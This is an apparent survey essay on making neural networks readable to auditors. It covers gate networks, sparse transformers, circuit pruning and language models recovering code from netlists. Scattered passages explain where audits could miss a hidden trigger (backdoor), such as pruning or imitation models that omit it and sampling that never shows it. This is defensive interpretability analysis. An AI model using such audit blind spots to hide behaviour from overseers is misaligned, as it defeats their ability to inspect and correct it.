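| Task | Bits per cell | Bits that the loss measures | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 8 | 1 | 22 |
| Game of Life | 1 | 1 | 336 |
| Colored stripes | 64 | 3 | 465 |
| Outline of a lizard | 128 | 1 | 577 |

In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A cell and its neighbors can form only 512 patterns, so the trained circuit can be verified by testing every one, and it gets them all right. Understanding how it works is harder. Miotti and colleagues draw the circuit but do not explain how its gates count neighbors, and a reader who had never heard of the game would have to extract a two-line rule from 336 gates.

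Miotti and colleagues say even less about how the stripes and lizard circuits work. The gate counts may exaggerate how hard these circuits are to understand, since they include gates with no path to the output, and removing such gates made the checkerboard circuit much smaller. They suggest that circuits grow with the complexity of the picture. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three pictures, and the two larger circuits also came from larger networks. They found training unstable and had to tune it heavily, which makes harder tasks difficult to try.

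### No remainder, but millions of gates

The checkerboard circuit is attractive to an auditor because it can be explained completely. Explanations of dense networks leave some of the behavior unaccounted for, but an explanation of a circuit of gates can account for all of it, because any two gates are either connected or not.

Large circuits lose much of this advantage. The largest image circuit has 61 million gates, and a person reading one gate per second nonstop would need almost two years to read it all. Skeptics therefore consider a gate network with millions of gates no more readable than a dense network with millions of units. People can understand either kind of network only in terms of larger parts with recognizable functions, and training doesn't mark where those parts are.

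Both sides are partly right, but an exact statement about a group of gates is useful only after a reader has found a group worth describing.

### Labels

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more general objection in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He uses a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand because of its labels, but the calculations don't use them. A programmer could replace "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings and get the same answers, though the model would no longer mean anything to a reader. With different labels, the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature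 and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting a model's parts to things in the world, and he thinks labels can give the false impression that somebody has done this. Calling a variable "tree" does not make it respond to trees. He even considers it somewhat fortunate that deep learning succeeded, since nobody looks at millions of unnamed neurons and thinks they understand them.

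The designer of a trained gate network knows what each input bit stands for and which class each output gate counts towards. Close to the inputs, this can be enough to explain what a gate detects. Suppose one bit is 1 when a pixel's brightness exceeds 0.25 and another is 1 when it exceeds 0.5. An XOR gate that takes both bits is 1 exactly when the brightness is above 0.25 but not above 0.5, so it can be called a detector for fairly dark pixels. In a shallow network whose inputs are facts about loan applicants, many gates might have descriptions of this kind. Ten layers into an image network, a gate can depend on a thousand such bits, and knowing what the inputs and outputs mean is little help in describing it. In the lizard automaton, 127 of the 128 bits in each cell have no assigned meaning.

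Several people replied to Wentworth that a difference of degree can matter. A model that solves a problem with 5 unlabeled parameters is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, though people can't read a model with a trillion parameters any more than one with a quadrillion. By this standard, a gate network is more readable only if it doesn't need many more parts than a dense network, and each gate computes far less than a neuron.

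Another reply was that a model's structure limits what it can be doing. A program that draws conclusions from a diagram like Pearl's follows a known procedure. If researchers found a neural network following the same procedure internally, they would count it as great progress even if they could not label any of its nodes. This reply hardly applies to gate networks, because gates can compute any function and so do little to restrict the method that training finds.

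A circuit's simple wiring is more useful once somebody has worked out what some of the gates respond to. If a reader knows that one gate responds to wheels and another to windows, a third gate that takes the AND of the two is easy to understand. In a dense network, those two signals would reach thousands of neurons, mixed with many other signals.

Wentworth has also applied his argument to training methods that aim for readable models. In his view, a constraint such as "use only gates" or "use few connections" produces a tidy model only if the subject itself has a tidy description in those terms. If the designers have misjudged which concepts the world divides into, the model will still be messy. One reply is that the model may work badly instead, in which case designers can vary the strength of the constraint. A weak constraint leaves the model as messy as before and a strong one ruins its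 performance, but one in between might produce a model that people can learn from. A good guess about the right concepts could even make a model more capable, since training would have less to search through. Another reply is that a readable model would be worth having even if it were far less capable than the best ones, because researchers could use it to study how such models work.

The weak results of gate networks on photographs suggest that two-input gates are not a natural way to describe such images, although they clearly suit checkerboards.

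### A chip with nothing hidden

An experiment on a computer chip shows that a complete wiring diagram can reveal little about how a circuit works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari game console. Engineers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections of all 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up its gates, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly while it started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then tested whether standard methods from brain research would reveal how the chip works. Electrical engineers fully understand the chip, which fetches instructions, decodes them and sends numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic.

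One method was to disable each transistor in turn and see which games still started. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 no game started. Disabling any of the other 385 stopped some games but not others, and a few of these transistors seemed to be needed only for Donkey Kong. But transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as helping to add two bits, and one game may happen to need a sum that another doesn't. Interpretability researchers use the same technique when they switch off part of a neural network to see what it can no longer do.

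Other methods were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity did recover the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but they explain little about how the chip computes.

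The experiment doesn't show that a chip of this size is beyond human understanding, because it tested only particular methods, and none of them involved reading the circuit as an engineer would. It was also easier in one respect than auditing a trained network. People designed the chip out of separate modules, so there was a good explanation to find, but a circuit trained by gradient descent need not have modules.

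### People checking logical rules

Many researchers have assumed that rules in formal logic are easy to read, and that people can therefore use them to predict what a system will do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that called models or rules in temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

Siu and colleagues, who work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, ran such a test with signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about what must happen when. For example,

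$$G_{[0,30]}(d > 1) \;\land\; F_{[0,30]}(\text{at goal})$$

means that a robot's distance $d$ from its opponent stays above 1 at every step from 0 to 30, and that the robot reaches the goal at some point in that time. If the first interval ended at step 20, a robot could obey the rule and still run into its opponent at step 25.

The 62 participants saw maps of a simple capture-the-flag game along with rules for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them. The rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Each person judged 30 cases, and the average score was 45%. Half of the rules in the full set guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

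Most mistakes were the dangerous kind, in which participants thought the rules guaranteed a win when they allowed a loss. Participants were wrong about such rules more often than right, though they usually recognized rules that did guarantee a win. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people found one winning plan and stopped looking. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. The 13 people who knew formal methods did slightly better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

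In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten longer rules of 43 to 97 symbols. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A control group only read the rules. Two other groups had to draw robot paths that obeyed the rules before answering, and for one of these groups the software rejected any path that broke the rules.

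| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Most participants had little training in logic and only one session to learn the task, so professional auditors might do better. Temporal logic also differs from a circuit of gates. But the participants had advantages over someone reading a trained circuit, because the formulas were far shorter than even the Game of Life circuit and their symbols referred to known things, such as the robot's position and the time.

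Both studies asked people to consider every possible plan, a task that suits a solver better than a person. One of Hurley's participants imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and asked whether the rules would stop it, much as a solver searches for a counterexample. Auditors should probably leave that search to software wherever they can. They still have to write the specification, which is also error-prone. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied a related logic and found that translating English into formulas caused the most errors. Experienced researchers made mistakes similar to those of learners.

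### What simplification can do for a reader

Chip designers have long used programs that reduce the number of gates in a circuit without changing its function. These programs remove gates that cannot affect the output, replace gates that only copy an input with wires, and merge gates whose outputs always match. Anyone trying to understand a trained network should run one first, because training leaves many gates that do nothing useful.

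These programs can remove more gates if they are given the rules the designer used to encode the data. For example, one bit might record whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5, and another whether it is brighter than 0.25. Any pixel brighter than 0.5 is also brighter than 0.25, so an AND gate that combines the two bits always equals the first, and the program can delete the gate. The smaller circuit matches the original only on bit patterns that real data can produce, but that is enough for most audits.

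Exact simplification is also safer for auditing than pruning a neural network, because it preserves the circuit's output on every input. A hidden trigger that responds to a single rare input therefore stays in the smaller circuit, where the auditor can find it. Pruning removes parts that seem to matter little on a sample of inputs, so it can remove the trigger from the copy the auditor studies while the original model still contains it.

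But a circuit with fewer gates is not always easier to read. This formula takes a majority vote of three bits:

$$(a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } (a \text{ AND } c) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND } c).$$

It uses five gates. A simplification program can save one by rewriting it as

$$(a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } (c \text{ AND } (a \text{ OR } b)).$$

Most people would understand the first version sooner, because it lists the three pairs that can form a majority. In larger circuits, the same kind of optimization spreads an addition across so many gates that it is hard to recognize. Neither version contains the word "majority". A simplification program can show that two circuits are equivalent, but it can't identify the concept they compute unless somebody has put it in the program's library.

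### Language models as readers

Language models can draw on many concepts to suggest names for what a circuit does. Two studies from November 2026 tested whether they could turn a hardware circuit's netlist (its list of gates and wires) into the kind of code that engineers write, with numbers, additions and conditions.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, gave a language model a set of analysis tools, including programs that recognize common arithmetic. In one case, the tools found that a truth table with 256 rows and eight output bits computed the product of two four-bit numbers, so a single multiplication replaced the table. In a harder case, those programs failed and the language model had to experiment. It had narrowed the problem to the sum of two inputs, so it tried sums on either side of a likely boundary. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but 512 contributed −512.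 This happens when a circuit stores a sum in ten bits and uses the first bit to mark negative numbers. After the model corrected for this, its code passed an exact check against the circuit.

The system recovered code for all 30 circuits from a design contest and proved each version equivalent to the original. Many of these circuits compute arithmetic operations, which have standard names and a limited number of forms, so the system could look for known patterns.

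Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, worked with a wider range of circuits, including small controllers and processors with memory. They hid all the names and converted everything into basic gates. An equivalence proof alone would not show that a language model had understood anything, since it could copy the netlist gate by gate and pass. They therefore also measured how many true/false operations the new code had eliminated:

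$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{operations in the answer}}{\text{operations in the netlist}}.$$

$R$ is 0 for a copy and close to 1 for code that replaces a chain of XOR and AND gates with "counter + 1". An answer counted as a success if a program proved it equivalent and $R$ was above 0.6.

A language model given the whole netlist at once succeeded in 7 of 152 attempts. Efe and colleagues then divided each netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next values of a group of related memory bits. Separate copies of the model rewrote the pieces, a program checked every rewrite, and further copies combined the results. This succeeded in 88 of 119 runs. Other ways of dividing the netlist failed, even when the pieces were just as manageable, so a reader seems to need pieces that each perform a complete function.

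| Circuit | Gates | Language model | Whole netlist | In pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small controller (b10) | 111 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 10 |
| Same | 111 | GPT-6.1-sol | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Queue with 16 entries | 486 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 13 | 10 of 10 |
| Small processor core | 1,648 | GPT-6.1-sol | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DES cipher | 3,375 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

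A circuit's size was a poor predictor of how hard it was to recover. The same model failed on a controller with 111 gates but succeeded every time on a queue with 486. An earlier version of the method recovered a processor with 20,794 gates in one of two runs. Language models might have recognized some of these public designs, but the method also outperformed whole-netlist prompting on five designs that Efe and colleagues had not used while developing it.

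These results weaken the size objection, because a language model can work through thousands of gates and a proof can catch its mistakes. Short code that a program has proved equivalent to the circuit would be especially useful to an auditor. Any hidden trigger in the circuit must also be in the code, and an odd condition should be easier to notice in fifty lines than among thousands of gates.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this approach on a trained gate network, where it could be much harder to apply. Efe and colleagues' circuits were all compiled into gates from readable code, so a compact description existed. A network trained on photographs may have no description much shorter than the circuit itself.

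The names are also unproved. In one recovered design, the language model called some signals "phase" and "shift_en" (short for "shift enable"). The proof covers only what the code does, so it would succeed even if the names were misleading. An auditor can often check a name in hardware, because a term like "counter" has an exact definition that a solver can test. But if a language model called a gate in an image network a wheel detector, the auditor would have no formula for a wheel to check it against. The auditor would have to test the gate on photographs with and without wheels, as researchers do with a neuron.

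## Training language models with very few connections

People have read circuits that draw checkerboards or run on chips, but gate networks still handle language poorly. To make a language model that people can read, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small models in which almost every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The remaining weights are still real numbers, so these models show how much having few connections helps a human reader even without discrete values.

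### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are transformers that read Python code and predict what comes next. A transformer splits text into tokens, such as words, brackets or opening quotation marks. For each token it stores a long list of numbers, and each place in the list is called a channel. Each layer in turn reads some channels and adds its results to others. Some layers consist of neurons and process each token separately. The rest are attention layers, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones.

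In a dense transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel. Gao and colleagues prevent this by keeping only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix (the table of weights between one set of units and the next) after each training update and setting the rest to zero. They still calculate updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

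The program also limits the signals by keeping the largest quarter of the values at many points in the network and setting the rest to zero. This moderate limit helped, but a stricter one gave a worse balance between capability and readability.

One part of the model stays dense. For every pair of tokens, a table stores a number that makes the second more or less likely to follow the first. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but a reader already knows what each one means. The table also means that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

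Setting more weights to zero makes a model of fixed size less capable. Gao and colleagues improved both capability and readability by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible places for them.

### Cutting out a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read in full, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that performs a single task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different code to add to each.

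They then prune the model, removing as many nodes as possible. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the main channels. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node $i$ gets an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and stays in the circuit only while this number is above zero:

$$x_i' = m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

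Here $x_i$ is the node's normal value and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training text. Freezing a node at this average, called mean ablation, removes any information it carried about the current input.

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the numbers $\tau_i$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda k,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $\lambda$ is a size penalty for each one. Because each node is either in or out, the program uses a straight-through estimator, as for gates. The search looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

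Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well, and the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. They also tested whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. By these tests it was both, because the model could still do the task when they froze everything outside the circuit, and performance collapsed when they froze only the few nodes in it.

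### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either type of quotation mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. A later attention layer finds the token where the detector is on and copies the recorded type to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model write a double quote, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

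An attention layer weights each earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. Here the quote detector supplies the key. The query seemed to be the same everywhere, so Gao and colleagues tested replacing it with a constant across all the training text. This raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as removing the query did.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, and the explanation leaves out the other 32. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full range of training code, only some had exactly the same meaning everywhere.

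### A bracket counter that miscounts

In another task, the model must decide whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. In the model's circuit, each opening bracket switches on a detector. An attention layer averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A later attention layer compares this average with a threshold, and the model writes two brackets if the average is higher.

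An average is not a count, however:

$$\text{signal} \approx \frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}.$$

A person who understands this mechanism can predict two mistakes. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list should raise the signal, so that the model closes a simple list twice. A long nested list should dilute the signal. Two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 50 give 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input, and the model made both mistakes. The complete, unpruned model also made the second mistake, as did dense models of similar capability.

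An auditor who has read the circuit would know to test whether the length of a list affects its closing brackets, even though nobody had specified that it must not.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple to interpret by hand, so these were favorable cases. Each took about a day's work. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks a variable's type. One attention layer copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns it a value, and a later layer finds that name and copies the type from there.

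Gao and colleagues also found each circuit by pruning for a chosen task, whereas an auditor looking for unknown behavior has no task to prune for. They are optimistic that a reader could find the quote circuit without a task, by following its 41 connections. The main channels of the bracket counter have 283 connections, and parts left out of its description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task. When Gao announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum (leogao, 2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, presuming that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

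Training with few connections also did not make the signals discrete. Gao and colleagues tried restricting every node in a circuit to two values. This often worked, but the results were noisy, and it generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights. One channel in the bracket counter needs three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. With fewer connections, each signal may have to carry more information, which would make it harder to build a language model with both few connections and discrete values.

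### What the zeros cost

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as dense models of similar capability. A sparse model has many more neurons than a dense one that performs equally well, and current methods still spend computation on most of the weights that are zero.

The hardware is one reason. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train language models, get most of their speed from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights, and the chip moves and multiplies all the zeros too. It can instead process the nonzero weights individually, but on Nvidia's H100 the block units perform about 989 trillion operations a second and the other units about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that processing nonzero weights individually is faster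 only when they make up less than 1% of the total.

A special chip would not fully solve this problem. It would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which takes up room that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. A gate network avoids this when its connections are permanent wires, but then the chip can run only that network. In training, the program also has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which ones to keep, so part of the work stays dense however well the chip handles zeros.

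Later work has made sparse models more efficient, but mostly for reasons other than making their circuits readable. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes new GPU software that exploits scattered zeros in models with billions of weights. The software made running the models up to 20.5% faster and training them up to 21.9% faster. These gains are useful to a company but tiny compared with a factor of 100. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations when training data is limited. However, fewer operations do not always take less time on a GPU, and a level of sparsity chosen for efficiency may not leave circuits that a person can read.

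Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed both this limit and the amount of computing required as unsolved. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so it did not help. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. They aim instead for a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, so that researchers could study it to learn what to look for in larger models.

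### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model might also help to explain a dense one directly. Gao and colleagues took a small dense transformer that was already trained and trained a sparse one alongside it. A bridge before each layer translates between the two models' channels. It has an encoder $f_i$, which turns the dense model's values $h_i^{d}$ into sparse ones $h_i^{s}$, and a decoder $g_i$, which does the reverse. Training reduces the translation errors:

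$$\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\, h_i^{s}\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\, h_i^{d}\big)\Big],$$

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the values. Accurate translation is not enough, because the two models could still process the values differently. Training therefore also includes runs that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and it rewards these mixed runs for giving the dense model's answer.

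To test the result, Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that began with a double quote. They set the sparse model's channel for quote type to its single-quote value, then used the bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second edit, using a channel that helps decide whether a line of code ends in a colon, also changed the dense model's answer in the expected direction, though less strongly.

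These edits are evidence that the dense model represents quote types in a way that corresponds to the sparse channel, but they can't establish that the sparse model contains everything the dense one does. A hidden trigger could be missing from the sparse model, as it could from any imitation. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. But the auditor would again have to choose the behavior in advance.

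### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Pruning searches for any small circuit that does well on a task, and that circuit may not be the one the model uses. Faithfulness is the degree to which an extracted explanation matches what the full model computes. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested faithfulness by repeating the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss, and on the third only some of them did. The circuits looked readable, but several were misleading.

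One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence, and pruning found circuits of around 10 nodes for it. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this nonsense rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. Removing selected parts of the model had produced a behavior that the full model did not have.

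Nodes could also play different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. One node was negative for women's names in the circuit, but positive for men's names in the full model. Another detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model. In one of the pronoun circuits, pruning removed the mechanism that directs attention to the name. The circuit spread its attention evenly over all the words and still worked, because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. Someone who studied only this circuit would have missed an important part of how the full model solves the task.

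The most worrying result for an auditor is that a pruned circuit can behave differently from the full model on new inputs. The model had to complete sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Samuel urged", where the right answer is "her" because it refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model using only sentences that named a man and a woman. On these sentences, the model could always get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both people have the same gender, the second rule is always wrong. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it cannot have been relying on the second rule alone. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that used only the second rule. An auditor who trusted one of those circuits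 would have predicted errors that the full model usually does not make.

Drori traced part of the problem to a step that keeps a transformer's values at a steady size. After pruning has removed most of a signal, this step amplifies what is left, so a few minor nodes can appear to perform the whole task. Holding the amplification at its level in the full model made the circuits much larger. They also followed the right rule more often in a larger model, but less often in a smaller one.

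Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values because that gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that using the averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The experiments therefore do not show how many of OpenAI's circuits are unfaithful. The bracket counter, at least, correctly predicted mistakes in the complete model, which would be unlikely if the circuit were an artifact of pruning.

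Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. Drori proposes agreeing on a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One strict candidate for the measure is causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them must not matter. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with any other value it takes during training must not matter either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass, and they found the second requirement alone much harder to meet than mean ablation. Another suggestion, from the discussion of Drori's post, is to remove random or deliberately difficult subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend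 on one particular set of nodes being absent.

Agreeing on a measure may be difficult. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found in controlled experiments that faithfulness scores can rank a worse circuit above a better one. Sheng and Fu (2026) found in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the choice of what to compare also matters. They trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They then compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads (the separate units within attention layers) in a dense version and one with 75% of its weights set to zero, to see whether the two used the same circuit. The overlap was high, but it fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. When they compared groups of connections in the two versions, the overlap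 was low, sometimes barely more than chance.

Low overlap makes it harder to assume that a circuit from a sparse model will also be found in a dense one. It does not prove that the two models work differently, since they could carry out the same method in different places. Sheng and Fu did find some specialized components, which appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for single rules. Removing these components from the sparse model reduced its accuracy on the combined proofs and left its accuracy on the single rules largely intact.

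### Explaining one weight at a time

An auditor who doesn't know which task to prune for could start from the weights instead. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time to find the inputs on which it matters. They set the weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text and noted where its predictions changed most. A language model then used those passages to write up to 100 candidate conditions for when the weight matters, as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

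To test a condition $f$, they switched the weight on only where $f$ was true and measured how much of its contribution returned:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

$\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the loss of the normal model, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight always off, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight on only where the condition holds. A second test switched the weight on only where the condition was false. A condition passed if the first test restored at least 75% of the weight's effect and the second restored no more than 25%. The condition also had to be true for at most half of the tokens, since one that is almost always true would pass without explaining anything. For the "import or from" weight, the two results were 100% and 0%.

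In the sparse models, 20 to 30% of weights with a large effect on the loss had a condition that also worked on new text, compared with 0 to 3% in dense models. The table covers all the sampled nonzero weights, regardless of their effect on the loss. In the strictest test, a condition had to work reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
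|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they have the same design and training text. It also involves no pruning, so the flaws Drori found in the pruning method do not affect it. The exact percentages are less informative, because they varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the conditions, although the four models always ranked in the same order.

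A condition describes when a weight matters but not what it does. Most of the conditions involved a single token, and none could express a property like "inside an open string", which depends on text much further back. Some weights may therefore have simple explanations that the method cannot find.

The method could also miss a hidden trigger. A weight that matters only when the trigger appears would have almost no effect on average, and the method is least reliable for weights with small effects. If the trigger never occurred in the sample, the weight would seem to do nothing. Weights of exactly zero offer a firmer guarantee, because those connections contribute nothing on any input.

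### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Developers can make other parts of a transformer sparse with less overhead. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer, at most eight of which are active for any token. The model has eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss.

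Korznikov and colleagues measured readability by having a language model describe what each of 100 neurons responds to and then predict, from that description alone, whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense one, compared with 50% for guessing. One neuron, for example, responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. The team also extracted circuits for individual sentences, with a median of 12 neurons per circuit. These circuits need the same caution as Drori's, because the method again sets all the other neurons to zero and each circuit only has to work on one sentence.

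Another option is to change a model that somebody has already trained. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added an on/off switch to every link that attention can make between two tokens. Further training then turned off as many links as possible while keeping the loss below a limit $\tau$:

$$\min \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \leq \tau.$$

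Here $|A_l|$ is the number of links still on in layer $l$. In OLMo, a language model with 7 billion weights, 0.44% of the links stayed on, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. This method works on far larger models than OpenAI's, but it simplifies only the routes between tokens. The attention heads and layers of neurons at either end of each route remain dense, so it is easier to see where information goes than what happens to it there.

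Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, came closer to making the weights themselves sparse after training. They replaced each dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit, which reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and then adjusted the nonzero values to repair the accumulated errors. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch by OpenAI's method with the same number of nonzero weights. Producing it took 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.88 billion for the model trained from scratch. Its circuits were about as good as that model's on two of four tasks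 and better on the other two.

The method therefore achieves moderate sparsity with little compute, setting about 68% of the weights to zero, but it has not been tested at the 99.9% sparsity of OpenAI's sparsest models. The sparse version approximates GPT-2, so an auditor could be sure of reading the deployed model only if the sparse version itself were deployed.

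## Turning networks into programs

Even the sparsest language model is a set of real-valued weights, and a reader has to work out which algorithm they implement. If a network came in the form of a program, an auditor could read the algorithm in the code and use all the tools that programmers have spent decades building to test, debug and prove things about code.

### Transformers that convert to Python

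*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts the transformer so that each part corresponds to a few lines of Python. A Transformer Program stores each intermediate result as a separate named variable, whereas an ordinary transformer adds these results together in shared channels. For each attention head, training selects one variable as the query and one as the key, and learns a table that pairs every query value with one key value. The head then copies a value from the nearest token that matches. Layers of neurons become lookup tables. As with logic gates, every choice starts as a mixture of options, which training gradually sharpens into one.

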